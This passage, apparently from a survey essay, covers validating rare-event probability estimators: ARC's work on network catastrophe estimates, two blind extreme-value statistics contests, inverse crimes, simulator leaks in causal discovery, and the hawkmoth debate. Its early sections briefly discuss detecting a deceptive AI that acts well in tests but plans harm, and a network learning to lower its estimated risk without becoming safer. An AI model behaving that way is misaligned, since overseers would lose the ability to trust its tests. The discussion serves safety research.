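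One remedy is to use a second model to generate realistic inputs and treat the two models as one larger network. The resulting estimate applies to the inputs the second model generates, which may differ from those of real users. Another remedy is to fit a distribution to examples of real inputs and then analyze the network mathematically on that distribution. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, defends learning about inputs from examples. It argues that although training may have shaped a network to look safe, nothing has shaped how often users ask homework questions to deceive anyone. According to the account, the Center has spent very little time on this problem. Fitting a distribution also brings back the problem of learning from examples, because the rare inputs that matter most may be missing from them.

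### Why the estimates could still be useful

Wu and Hilton give two reasons to care about failures that never appear in training. One is that a failure with a probability of one in a billion per request would happen about once a day in a service that handles a billion requests a day. The other is that a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common.

To guard against such a change, they suggest a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least some probability. Suppose the broad distribution $D$ gives every input at least $w$ times its probability under the real distribution $D'$. Then

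$$P_{D'}(\text{catastrophe}) \le \frac{P_D(\text{catastrophe})}{w}.$$

If $w$ is one in a million, showing that the real risk is below one in a million requires an estimate below $10^{-12}$ under the broad distribution $D$. A broad distribution therefore protects against unknown inputs only if the estimator can handle much smaller probabilities. Underestimating the probability under $D$ would also invalidate the bound.

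The Alignment Research Center applies similar reasoning to red teams, which look for inputs that make a system misbehave. Even if a red team finds nothing, its way of generating inputs has some probability of success, and estimating that probability could reveal a danger the team missed. The Center's hardest example is a network that misbehaves only when shown the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice. No red team could write that input, so the Center wants to be able to describe distributions that include inputs nobody can produce.

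Rough estimates may be enough to detect a system that behaves well in tests but plans to cause harm later. Such a system might occasionally mistake a test for real use. The Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident, so a deceptive system would take them far more often than a harmless one, even if both rates were tiny. An estimator would then only need to tell the two rates apart. This requires a detector that recognizes catastrophic actions and an estimator that does not entirely miss the deceptive system's rare mistakes.

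Developers could also train a network to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. With a search method, this means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. A method that uses activations or weights could reduce the risk of failures for which nobody has found an example. But the estimator would have to stay accurate while training pushed its output down, or the network might learn to lower the estimate without becoming safer. So far, Wu and colleagues have used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another with random weights. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights of the network being trained are no longer random.

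## Blind contests on simulated extremes

Researchers who test their own method in a world they built can see the answer while they are still adjusting it. A blind contest prevents this because one group builds the world and keeps its rules secret, and other groups submit their estimates before they learn the true values. The Extreme Value Analysis conference, a meeting of statisticians who study rare extremes, held such contests in 2023 and 2025. The first used Utopia, an imaginary country whose data came from formulas, and the second used a climate model.

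### Four tasks in Utopia

Seven teams entered the 2023 contest, which Rohrbeck and colleagues set in the simulated world of Utopia. The teams received daily records of an environmental variable from Utopia's capital, an island with three sites and a larger island with 50. The records covered 50 years for the larger island and 70 years for the other two places, with 300 days in each year. The designers told the teams that knowledge of Earth's environment did not apply in Utopia, so they had to rely on the data.

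There were four tasks, and the organizers computed the truth differently for each:

- In the quantile task, teams gave estimates and 50% intervals for 100 one-in-10,000 levels in the capital, each under different conditions, such as season and wind speed. The organizers simulated 30 million draws per set of conditions to measure how often the variable passed 112. In most cases they then used an exact formula for the tail above that level.
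- In the design-level task, teams estimated the capital's once-in-200-years level. The organizers took the true level from 50 million simulated days, about 830 of which exceeded it.
- In the three-site task, teams estimated the probability that all three sites exceed 6 on the same day, and the probability that two particular sites exceed 7 while the third stays below its median. The organizers counted such days among 420 million simulated ones.
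- In the 50-site task, teams estimated the probability that all 50 sites exceed a high level on the same day. In one version, half of the sites had a level they pass once a year and the other half a level they pass once a month. In the other version, every site had the once-a-year level. The organizers averaged a formula over 250,000 draws of five hidden variables.

The true probabilities in the three-site task were $5.38 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.98 \times 10^{-5}$. The two events occurred on roughly 22,600 and 12,500 simulated days, so the error in these reference values is below 1%. The teams' record of 21,000 days would contain, on average, about one day of the first event and 0.6 of the second. In the 50-site task, the true probabilities were $8.4 \times 10^{-23}$ and $5.4 \times 10^{-25}$, far too small to estimate by counting days in a simulation.

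The table shows how many of the 100 true levels each team's 50% intervals covered, followed by its rank in each task. The teams appear in their final order.

| Team | True levels covered | Quantile rank | Design-level rank | Three-site rank | 50-site rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KAUST (Yalla) | 36 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Seoul (SHSmultiscale) | 41 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Geneva (genEVA) | 30 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
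| Montreal and Kanpur (Yahabe) | 36 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Bath (Uniofbathtopia) | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Lancaster and Maynooth (Lancopula Utopiversity) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Glasgow (Wee Extremes) | 64 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

### One tail model, seven answers

Six of the seven teams were overconfident in the quantile task. Only the Seoul team, with 41 intervals that contained the true level, fell within the range of 40 to 60 that a perfect method would usually achieve. The Bath and Lancaster–Maynooth teams covered very few true levels because biased estimates put their intervals in the wrong place. The Geneva team's estimates were the best centered on the truth, but its intervals were so narrow that only 30 contained it.

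All seven teams had started from the same model of the tail, the generalized Pareto distribution. It applies to values above a high threshold $u$ and gives the chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than $x$:

$$P(Y > u + x \mid Y > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape. A positive $\xi$ gives a power-law tail, a negative $\xi$ gives a tail with an upper limit, and when $\xi$ is zero the formula becomes the exponential $e^{-x/\sigma}$.

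Small differences in $\xi$ greatly change the probability of values far above the threshold. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and consider a level 9.2 above the threshold. With $\xi = 0$, about one in 10,000 of the values above the threshold reaches that level. With $\xi = 0.1$, about one in 700 does, and with $\xi = -0.1$, about one in 90 billion. The usual estimate of $\xi$ from $k$ values above the threshold has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, according to a formula in Boulin and Haufs (2025), *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*. With 100 values, the standard error is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these three cases with any confidence.

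The teams also had to decide where to put the threshold and how the tail should vary with conditions. Most let the tail's parameters change smoothly, while the Geneva team used neural networks. The Bath team grouped similar conditions and pooled the data within each group, so its estimates varied too little. The teams were right to start from a generalized Pareto distribution, which Utopia's tail followed exactly above 112, with $\xi$ about −0.10 and a scale that depended on three of the eight recorded conditions.

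How teams computed their intervals also mattered. Most used a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many artificial datasets to see how much the answer varies. The Seoul, KAUST and Glasgow teams resampled the real data to create these datasets, and their intervals contained 41, 36 and 64 of the true levels, respectively. The Geneva and Lancaster–Maynooth teams relied partly on their fitted models, and their intervals contained 30 and 6. If a fitted model is wrong, artificial data generated from it will not reveal the error, and Rohrbeck and colleagues blame this approach for intervals that were too short.

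In the design-level task, all seven final answers were above the true level, which the scoring penalised less than being below it, and the top four were very close together. Rohrbeck and colleagues would have averaged the models from the quantile task over all the recorded conditions. Only the Montreal–Kanpur team did this, and it came third, behind two teams that fitted the tail of the capital's record without using the conditions directly.

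### Assumptions that happened to fit

In the three-site and 50-site tasks, the organizers told the teams the exact distribution at each site. The hard part was estimating how strongly extremes at different sites depend on each other.

If the three sites were independent, the probability that all of them exceed 6 on the same day would be about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. The true probability is about 3,500 times higher. Nearly all the teams underestimated both three-site probabilities.

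The organizers had made each site's value the largest of several hidden components, each shared with one or both of the other sites. Some of these links persist however extreme the values become, so when one site has an extreme value, there is always a substantial chance of an equally extreme value at another, which statisticians call asymptotic dependence. Other links fade as the values become more extreme.

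The Bath team won this task with a method that allows only lasting links or complete independence. Rohrbeck and colleagues describe these assumptions as strict but correct in this case. The KAUST team came a close second with a more flexible model that can also represent fading links, but the Montreal–Kanpur and Seoul teams used the same kind of model and came sixth and seventh. A tester who saw only the Bath team's score could not tell whether its method had learned the pattern of links from the data or assumed the right one from the start.

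In the simulated world, the strength of some links depended on an atmospheric variable, which the organizers had based on 70 years of measurements of pressure patterns over the North Atlantic. Some teams found no clear effect of this variable and left it out, but still performed well.

In the 50-site task, the answer depended almost entirely on how the sites were linked. The larger of the two probabilities would be about $10^{-97}$ if the sites were independent and one in 300 if the links were as strong as possible. The organizers divided the sites into five groups and used three kinds of dependence within them. They also varied the strength of the links over time so that teams would not recognize the formulas, which were similar to ones the organizers had often used in their own research.

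Almost all the teams found the five groups by checking which pairs of sites tended to have high values together. They then treated the groups as independent, although the hidden variables linked them weakly. Rohrbeck and colleagues doubt that this mistake affected the results much. In the three-safeguard world, the same kind of mistake makes the estimate wrong by a factor of eleven.

The editorial plots the preliminary and final answers on a scale from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-10}$ but doesn't list their values. As a group, the final answers were centered on the truth, and five teams did much better than the other two. The teams' exact ranking is less meaningful because the scoring rule was lenient toward underestimates.

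### Rankings that did not carry over

The Bath team was last in the quantile task and first in the three-site task, and the Seoul team's ranks were the reverse.

Apart from these extreme reversals, the rankings as a whole were also inconsistent. Rank correlation is 1 when the teams finish in the same order on two tasks and −1 when they finish in opposite orders. It was −0.64 between the quantile and three-site tasks. The average over all six pairs of tasks was −0.02, about what random rankings would produce. The KAUST team's consistency is only modest evidence of greater skill, because if all the rankings were random, some team would have an equally good set of ranks in about one contest in five.

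With only seven teams, a moderate difference in skill could easily go unnoticed. The teams also used different methods for different tasks, so a change in rank may reflect a change of method. But this does not explain every change, because the Seoul team used the same type of model in the three-site task, where it came last, and in the 50-site task, where it came second.

The contest was also not perfectly blind. Halfway through, the organizers told each team that had submitted answers how it ranked on each task. A team with a low rank then knew that something was wrong, and no team's answers to the three-site and 50-site tasks got worse after this feedback.

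### Fifty runs of a climate model

For the 2025 contest, the organizers used daily rainfall from 50 runs of the climate model CESM2. Each run simulates a different possible history of the weather over 165 years, from 1850 to 2014. The data came from a grid of 25 neighboring locations around Asheville, North Carolina. The organizers hid the locations and converted the rainfall to an invented unit, the Leadbetter, to keep teams from using outside information.

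They released four runs and withheld the other 46. Teams had to estimate how many times per run each of three events happens:

- Rainfall exceeds 1.7 Leadbetters at all 25 locations on the same day.
- Rainfall exceeds 5.7 Leadbetters at six or more locations on the same day.
- Rainfall exceeds 5 Leadbetters at three or more locations for at least two days in a row.

*Analysing Extreme Rainfall via a Geometric Framework* (Campbell, Grolmusova and colleagues, 2026) gives the true frequencies of the three events over all 50 runs as 0.24, 0.20 and 0.24 per run. These correspond to 12, 10 and 12 events in 8,250 simulated years, or a probability of three or four in a million per day. In the four released runs, the 25-location and six-location events never happened, and the two-day event happened once.

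The teams did not have to extrapolate far beyond the released data. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the day closest to the 25-location event in the released runs had at least 1.53 Leadbetters at every location. For the six-location event, the closest level was 5.53 Leadbetters.

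### Choosing a threshold by betting

De Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025) describe their winning entry in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*. They reduced the 25 locations to one number per day. For the 25-location event, this number was the lowest rainfall at any location, which exceeds 1.7 exactly when rainfall at every location does. They then fitted a tail above a threshold, adjusted it for the season, and fixed $\xi$ at zero to keep the extrapolation stable.

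The remaining problem was where to put the threshold. If it is too low, ordinary rainy days determine the shape of the tail. If it is too high, too few days remain for a reliable fit. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger compared thresholds with a betting game:

1. Fit the tail above a candidate threshold and simulate a set of extreme values from it.
2. Compare the third-largest simulated value with the third-largest observed value, then do the same for the second-largest and the largest.
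3. Before each comparison, let an imaginary gambler bet on whether the simulated value will be too high or too low, based on the errors so far.
4. Choose the threshold that leaves the gambler with the least money.

If a model's simulated values are consistently too high or too low, the gambler can learn the pattern and profit from it. Suppose the values are 0.4 too high in all three comparisons. The gambler bets nothing in the first round because there are no earlier errors to learn from, then gains 4% in the second and about 8% in the third, for a total of 12%. If the second value is 0.4 too low instead, the gambler loses 4% in that round and bets nothing in the third because there is no longer a pattern.

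This test is weak because three rounds contain only two real bets and each threshold gets only one simulated set of extremes. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger acknowledge that the scores change a great deal with five rounds instead of three, and that they have no systematic way to choose the number of rounds.

For the six-location event, the 99.95th percentile performed best as a threshold in the game, though it left only about 120 of the 240,900 released days for the fit. For the two-day event, the thresholds performed almost equally well, so the team used the same percentile.

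For the 25-location event, either the 90th or the 99.5th percentile did best in the game. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger distrusted this result because a plot of the model's extremes against the observed ones looked wrong, so they chose the 99.9th percentile. Their estimate was 0.12, half the true frequency. Those percentiles from the game would have given 0.22 or 0.26, and either estimate would have ranked first on that event. They later realized that such plots can be misleading, because the largest value in a sample tends to be higher than the model value plotted against it.

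The winners also tailored their answers to the scoring. They submitted frequencies in multiples of 0.02, since the truth was a whole number of events divided by 50. They used intervals of about 92% instead of the requested 95%, because the score rewarded narrow intervals. These intervals accounted for chance variation in the number of events but not for error in the estimated rate. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger say that the rounding and the narrower intervals contributed to their win, so it cannot be credited to the betting game alone.

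### How close the entries came

Yadav and Hazra (2026), in *Regression modeling of multivariate precipitation extremes under regular variation*, describe a much simpler entry from a team called DesiBoys. The team counted how often each event happened at lower rainfall levels, plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the level, and extended a straight line to the target. It tied for second place. According to Lancaster University's *STOR-i Student Team in EVA Conference (2025) Data Challenge*, the other second-place team was LancasterConditional, which used a detailed model of how rainfall extremes are linked across locations.

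The table compares the submitted estimates with the true values and with a plain count of events in the released runs. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger give a value only for the 25-location event.

| Source of estimate | 25 locations | Six locations | Two days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truth (50 runs) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Plain count (four runs) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| De Vilmarest and Wintenberger | 0.12 | – | – |
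| Yadav and Hazra | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Healy and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Boulin and Haufs | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Campbell and colleagues | 5.06 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

All but one of these teams' estimates were within a factor of four of the truth, which is impressive for events that barely appeared in the data. But simple answers would also have scored well. Yadav and Hazra ranked first on the two-day event with 0.25, the same answer that a plain count gives. The organizers scored estimates by squared error, so an answer of zero scores better than any estimate more than twice the truth. On the six-location event, zero would have scored better than the two estimates of 0.44.

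The exception was Campbell and colleagues' estimate for the 25-location event, which was 21 times too high. At 5.06 events per run, the four released runs should have contained about 20 events, but they contained none. Checking the estimate against those runs would have exposed the error without the withheld runs. After the contest, Campbell and colleagues revised their method, partly to account for changes over the seasons, and obtained estimates between 0.22 and 0.52 from the individual runs. Because they made these changes after the contest, the new estimates do not count as blind.

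Other teams' estimates depended heavily on choices they could not settle from the data. For the six-location event, Healy and colleagues initially let the tail's shape vary by month, which gave an estimate above 0.6. They considered that unrealistic and submitted 0.07, based on a constant shape. The true value was 0.20. For the 25-location event, they kept the monthly shapes, and their estimate was close to the true value.

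Boulin and Haufs found that their estimates were large with a low threshold, close to zero with a medium one and fairly stable with a high one. They identified the stable range by eye and averaged the estimates over it. Their team had won a preliminary round on three other events in the same data but did not win the final.

The teams' stated uncertainty was often too small here as well. Apart from the winners, the teams in the table submitted twelve 95% intervals, and only six contained the truth. Two of the others missed by less than 0.01. Yadav and Hazra's intervals contained the truth for all three events, but they were wide. Their interval for the 25-location event ran from 0.03 to 0.98 and ranked seventh.

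### Noise in the reference values

The organizers defined the true frequencies as counts over 50 runs, which made them exact for the contest's purposes but uncertain as estimates of the climate model's underlying rates. If events happen independently, a count of 12 has a standard error of about 3.5, or 0.07 per run. Even a team that knew the exact rate would typically have missed the contest's answer by about that much. Yadav and Hazra placed third with an error of 0.09 on the 25-location event. Another set of 50 runs might well have changed the order of the best entries.

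The contest also could not show which kind of tail was correct. The winners assumed an exponential tail, while Yadav and Hazra assumed a power law with an exponent of 6.44 for the 25-location event. Both assumptions could give reasonable answers over the short distance from the released data to the targets, but they would diverge farther out. If the two curves had the same height and slope at 1.7 Leadbetters, the power law would make an event at 3.4 Leadbetters seven times as likely as the exponential would.

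## Why success in synthetic worlds may not transfer

The contests in Utopia and the climate model tested how well statistical methods recover a simulator's behavior. Planners care about real floods, so a good result helps them only if it transfers, meaning the method also does well in the real world. A result may fail to transfer even if the contest was blind and the reference values were exact.

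### One model on both sides of the test

Inverse problems involve working backward from measurements to causes, such as finding the shape of a buried object from echoes. Wirgin's *The inverse crime* describes a suspect way of testing methods for solving these problems, in which researchers use the same theory, or nearly the same, both to generate the test data and to interpret them. The mathematicians Colton and Kress had called this trivial and advised against it, and Wirgin examines their judgment critically.

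An estimator can look too accurate when its test data are generated from its own assumptions. Suppose two sensors measure the noise from two leaks in a pipe, and a program calculates the strength of each leak by solving two equations. The program assumes that each sensor picks up the nearer leak at full strength and the farther one at 99%. If the leaks have strengths of 1 and 3, and the tester uses the same assumption to simulate the readings, they come to 3.97 and 3.99, and the program returns exactly 1 and 3. But if the real pipe passes on only 98% of the noise from the farther leak, the readings are 3.94 and 3.98, and the program returns about 0 and 4, missing the smaller leak because its assumption was off by one percentage point.

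The course notes *Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime* call such tests too favorable because they remove a mismatch that every real application has. The textbook chapter *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* says that using the same computational grid to simulate and to reconstruct can even give perfect results from noise-free data. The chapter still recommends starting with simulated data, because the source of a problem is hard to trace in a program that has run only on real measurements. If the leak program had failed on readings calculated from its own theory, the tester would have known that the code had a bug.

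Weather forecasters have the same difficulty when they test ways of feeding observations into a forecast model. They treat one model run as the real atmosphere, take simulated observations from it, and check how well the method reconstructs that run. In an identical-twin experiment, the same model also produces the forecasts, so any errors in how it represents clouds or mountains are in both the forecasts and the simulated atmosphere, and the test doesn't measure their effect. Forecasters can include some of these errors in the test by using a different model to simulate the atmosphere.

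Several of the tests of probability estimates share this weakness. In the exploding bandit, the true reward vector was always among the 1,024 that the agent considered. In the Neural Testbed, a random neural network with two hidden layers generates the data, and the seven methods that Osband and colleagues compared also use neural networks. When the methods predicted one label at a time, their average Kullback-Leibler divergences were all between 0.122 and 0.130. The more elaborate methods had little or no advantage over a plain network, although work on other datasets had suggested otherwise. Osband and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their generator matches the design of the methods, or because they tuned the methods for a different score.

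Changing the generator's width and activation function produced results highly correlated with the original ones. The findings therefore do not depend on one exact design. But every variant was still a neural network, so the comparison could not show how the methods would perform in a world with a different kind of structure.

### Worlds written by someone else

The obvious remedy is to have someone who doesn't know the estimator's assumptions build the world. A tester working alone can imitate this by building a world that deliberately violates them.

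Suppose three builders each write one of the earlier versions of the three-safeguard plant: with independent safeguards, with the sudden common cause, or with hot weather that raises all three failure rates together. One estimator multiplies the three failure rates. A more careful one looks at how often a given pair of safeguards is down on the same day, and attributes any excess over independence to a common cause that disables all three. With unlimited data, they would do as follows:

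| Plant | True daily probability | Multiplying the rates | Fitting a common cause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent safeguards | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | Correct | Correct |
| Sudden common cause | $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 11 times too low | Correct |
| Hot weather | $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5.8 times too low | 17 times too high |

If the careful estimator's designer had built all the plants, the test might have stopped after the second row with a perfect score. In the hot-weather plant, any two safeguards are down together about twice as often as they would be if they failed independently. The estimate is therefore that something disables all three about once in 10,000 days, but on most days when two are down, the third still works.

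Separate builders can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same textbooks and may all lack the same knowledge. Climate science has many modeling groups, but Frigg, Smith and Stainforth point out that all current climate models share systematic errors. They examined UKCP09, a British project that adjusts the output of a global climate model to make detailed projections up to 2100. They see little reason to expect such adjustments to correct for shared errors when the projections extrapolate to a changed climate. A test in which one climate model stands in for the Earth and another makes the predictions would not expose an error that both contain.

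### Simulators that give away the answer

A simulator can also contain a pattern that its builder never intended and that reveals the answer. The best-documented case comes from causal discovery, which tries to work out from measurements which variables influence which. Researchers often test these methods on simulated data. They draw a random graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, give each arrow a random strength, and add random noise to every variable. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the resulting data largely give away the order of causes and effects. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops.)

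The reason is that variance accumulates. If $A$ influences $B$ with strength $w$, and $N_B$ is the noise added to $B$, then $B = wA + N_B$ and

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) = w^2 \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(N_B).$$

Whenever the absolute value of $w$ is greater than 1, the effect $B$ varies more than its cause $A$. Benchmarks commonly draw that absolute value uniformly between 0.5 and 2, so this alone gives the effect the larger variance for two-thirds of the arrows. The noise in $B$ does the same for many others. With typical noise levels, the effect has the larger variance more than 93% of the time when the cause has no causes of its own. Variables farther along a chain of influences inherit variance from more ancestors.

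Reisach and colleagues measured this pattern with varsortability, the share of cause-to-effect paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 is about what chance would give, and 1 means that sorting the variables by increasing variance puts every cause before its effects. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in all their main simulations.

A deliberately simple method exploits the pattern by sorting the variables by variance, predicting each one from those before it in the list, and dropping the weak links. On simulated graphs with 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two respected methods that use continuous optimization to search for the best graph.

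An even cruder version worked on data with nonlinear influences. It sorts the variables by variance and draws an arrow from each variable to every later one. The table compares it with ordering the variables randomly. The scores measure how wrong someone would be if they used each graph to predict the effects of interventions, so lower is better.

| Type of graph | Varsortability | Sorted by variance | Random order |
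|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, one arrow per variable | 0.87 | 7.7 | 27.9 |
| Random, four arrows per variable | 0.95 | 25.2 | 63.1 |
| With hubs, one arrow per variable | 0.95 | 1.9 | 22.3 |
| With hubs, four arrows per variable | 0.98 | 7.6 | 59.5 |

NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest total squared error, which can have the same effect as explicitly sorting the variables. Suppose $A$ has a variance of 1 and $B$ equals $A$ plus noise with a variance of 1. The graph $A \to B$ leaves an error of 1 for $A$, which is unexplained, and 1 for $B$, for a total of 2. The reversed graph leaves 2 for $B$ and 0.5 for $A$, for a total of 2.5, so minimizing the error selects the correct graph. If $A$ is recorded in millimeters instead of centimeters, its variance becomes 100. The totals become 101 for the correct graph and 52 for the reversed one, so the change of units alone reverses the apparent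 direction of cause and effect.

In real data, the choice of units is often arbitrary. Reisach and colleagues calculated a varsortability of only 0.57 for a well-known set of protein measurements, and the methods did not consistently match their strong simulation results on it. A similar problem had appeared earlier in a climate competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The size of ordinary regression coefficients indicated which causal links existed, and simple regression on the raw data beat methods designed for causal discovery.

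Rescaling every variable to a variance of 1 removes the clue. When Reisach and colleagues did this, NOTEARS's results went from excellent to far worse. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise levels improved but still did not recover the true graph.

Rescaling leaves another clue to the direction of cause and effect. In a chain of four variables where every influence has strength 1 and every noise term has variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. After rescaling they are all 1, but the correlations between neighbors are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. The correlations rise because the share of each variable's variance that comes from the one before it grows along the chain. Reisach and colleagues showed that a rule based on this pattern identifies the direction of a chain correctly more than half the time.

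They recommend that future benchmarks include simple sorting methods as baselines. If a trivial rule does as well as a serious method, the benchmark has not shown that the serious method can do anything more. A catastrophe benchmark would need its own baselines. For example, a builder might create dangerous plants by adding a common cause to safe ones, and each addition might put an extra column in the log. An estimator could then identify the dangerous plants by counting columns. A column-counting baseline would expose this flaw, but someone would have to suspect the flaw before they thought to write one.

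### A nearly correct model of a fish pond

Even without a leak of this kind, an estimator may learn a slightly wrong world model. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) uses an imaginary fish pond to show how much damage a small error in a model's equations can do.

Let $r$ be the number of fish as a share of the most that the pond can hold, and let each generation last a week. A forecaster believes that the population follows the logistic map,

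$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t),$$

but the true law is

$$r_{t+1} = 0.9 \times 4r_t(1-r_t) + 0.32\,r_t(1 - 2r_t^2 + r_t^3).$$

The two laws are hard to tell apart on a graph. Their one-week predictions differ by at most 0.005, at $r = 0.853$, where one gives 0.500 and the other 0.495. But under the logistic map, small gaps double every week on average, so a gap of 0.005 can grow to cover much of the range from 0 to 1 within about seven weeks.

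The forecaster also cannot measure the starting population exactly, so Frigg and colleagues represented it by 1,024 slightly different values. They ran these forward under both laws, divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins, and counted how many values landed in each bin. After two and four weeks, the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks, they hardly overlapped, and the forecaster would have treated what actually happened as almost impossible. The error in the forecaster's law caused this failure, since a forecaster with the same measurements and the true law still gave informative probabilities.

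Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation for 2,048 starting distributions. After eight weeks, the two laws gave similar probabilities in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, the Kullback-Leibler divergence was 7 or more, so the outcomes the forecaster expected were typically over a thousand times less likely under the true law.

Frigg and colleagues also tested the four-week forecasts, which had looked much better, by imagining a casino that used them to set its odds. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. Each gambler always bet a tenth of their money on outcomes that the casino gave a probability within a certain range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. None of them knew anything the casino did not. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money. When the researchers tried the 2,048 starting distributions with casinos that each had £1 million, most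 of the casinos went bankrupt after a few rounds, and the last went bankrupt after 40.

Their tentative remedy is for the casino to shorten its odds so that it never treats an outcome as less likely than some minimum. Two gamblers still won with a minimum of 5%, one with 10%, and none with 20%. This would be little use for estimating catastrophes, because a guardrail that treated every event as at least 20% likely could not distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-ten risk, and would have to block both or allow both.

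### The dispute over the fish pond

Frigg and colleagues call the damage from small errors in a model's equations the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting conditions grow. They argue that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is free of this problem. They base this on the theory of structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its paths only slightly, and mathematicians have proved that many systems are not structurally stable. They acknowledge that they have a plausibility argument, but no proof, that unstable systems of this kind will generally produce bad probabilities.

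Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that most of these claims are overstated. They treat the fish pond as an argument by analogy and argue that many climate projects differ from it in ways that matter. Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, summarizes two of their objections. The first is that there is no general way to say how close two sets of equations are, so "a small error in the equations" has no clear meaning. The second is that much of climate modeling uses different methods from those in the example. Winsberg and Goodwin conclude that people have to judge each prediction on its own evidence.

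Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) challenge the mathematics in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. A single nearby set of equations that behaves differently can make a system structurally unstable, even if almost all the others give nearly the same predictions, and the difference does not have to be large. They note that the solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict the planets' positions extremely well. They add that the standard definition of structural stability does not apply to the logistic map, because it covers only maps that can run backward. In the logistic map, populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84 the following week, so the earlier population cannot be worked out from the later one. They also reject the claim that two laws must be similar because their predictions differ little over one week.

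Nabergall and colleagues do accept that errors in a model's structure can ruin a forecast. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, a European weather model predicted its landfall very accurately, while an American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They attribute the disagreement to small differences in the models' structure, which mattered more than uncertainty about the initial weather. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail and that structural instability limits probability forecasts in principle.

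The fish pond example shows that a world model can pass a demanding check on its next-step predictions and still give terrible probabilities a few steps later, so next-step accuracy is a poor reason to trust an estimate of a distant catastrophe. But one example can't show how often this happens, and the objections to the general theory are strong enough that a tester should measure the effect in each case. In a synthetic world, the tester can easily do this by changing the equations slightly, rerunning the simulation and seeing how far the catastrophe probability moves.

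Dethier argues that both sides focus too much on the comparison with chaos. The solar system is chaotic, but small differences take about five million years to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), so they make no difference to a prediction for next year. Dethier instead judges a conclusion by whether it is safe, meaning that it would survive changes to the assumptions that the evidence leaves open.

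In one of his examples, from astronomy, a planet moves in an ellipse. The Sun's pull must weaken with the square of the distance if the Sun is at one focus, but grow in proportion to the distance if the Sun is at the center. Astronomers of the 17th century could hardly tell the two cases apart for nearly circular orbits, so they could not safely derive the law of gravity from the shape of an orbit.

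Rare-event estimates can be unsafe in this sense even when the system isn't chaotic. In the three-safeguard plant, the probability of catastrophe depends on a common cause that barely shows up in everyday data.

### Hazards that nobody has thought of

Testers can vary only the assumptions they know they are making, and they can't add a hazard to a synthetic world until someone has thought of it.

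Nabergall and colleagues mention the hole in the ozone layer over the Antarctic. Chemicals called CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone there through reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. A model produces the hole only if it includes these reactions, whatever its starting conditions. A tester who used a model without them as a synthetic world could have run it for a million simulated years and obtained a precise probability, but that probability would have applied to a world where ozone holes do not form.

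An incomplete list of hazards can make a calculated risk far too low. Suppose an engineer considers every known way for a plant to fail and calculates a disaster probability of one in a billion per day. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the list omits a mechanism that causes a disaster once in 100,000 days. That possibility adds $0.01 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-7}$ to the daily probability, a hundred times the calculated risk. Ten thousand days without a disaster would hardly lower the 1% chance. The engineer would have to be almost certain that the list was complete to justify an estimate near one in a billion.

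In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith distinguish the best answer inside an imperfect simulation from the best estimate of a real-world quantity, and argue that decisions based on the real-world estimate are more robust. In the example, one in a billion is the answer inside the model. An estimate for the real plant must also allow for what the model leaves out, and no calculation within the model can supply that allowance.

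### Withholding whole families of mechanism

Testers can at least study how an estimator responds to a mechanism its designers did not expect. One team writes several types of hazard, such as parts that wear out, weather that affects several parts at once, sabotage, and failures that overload the remaining safeguards. The estimator's designers see examples of some types, and the testers test the estimator on plants with the other types.

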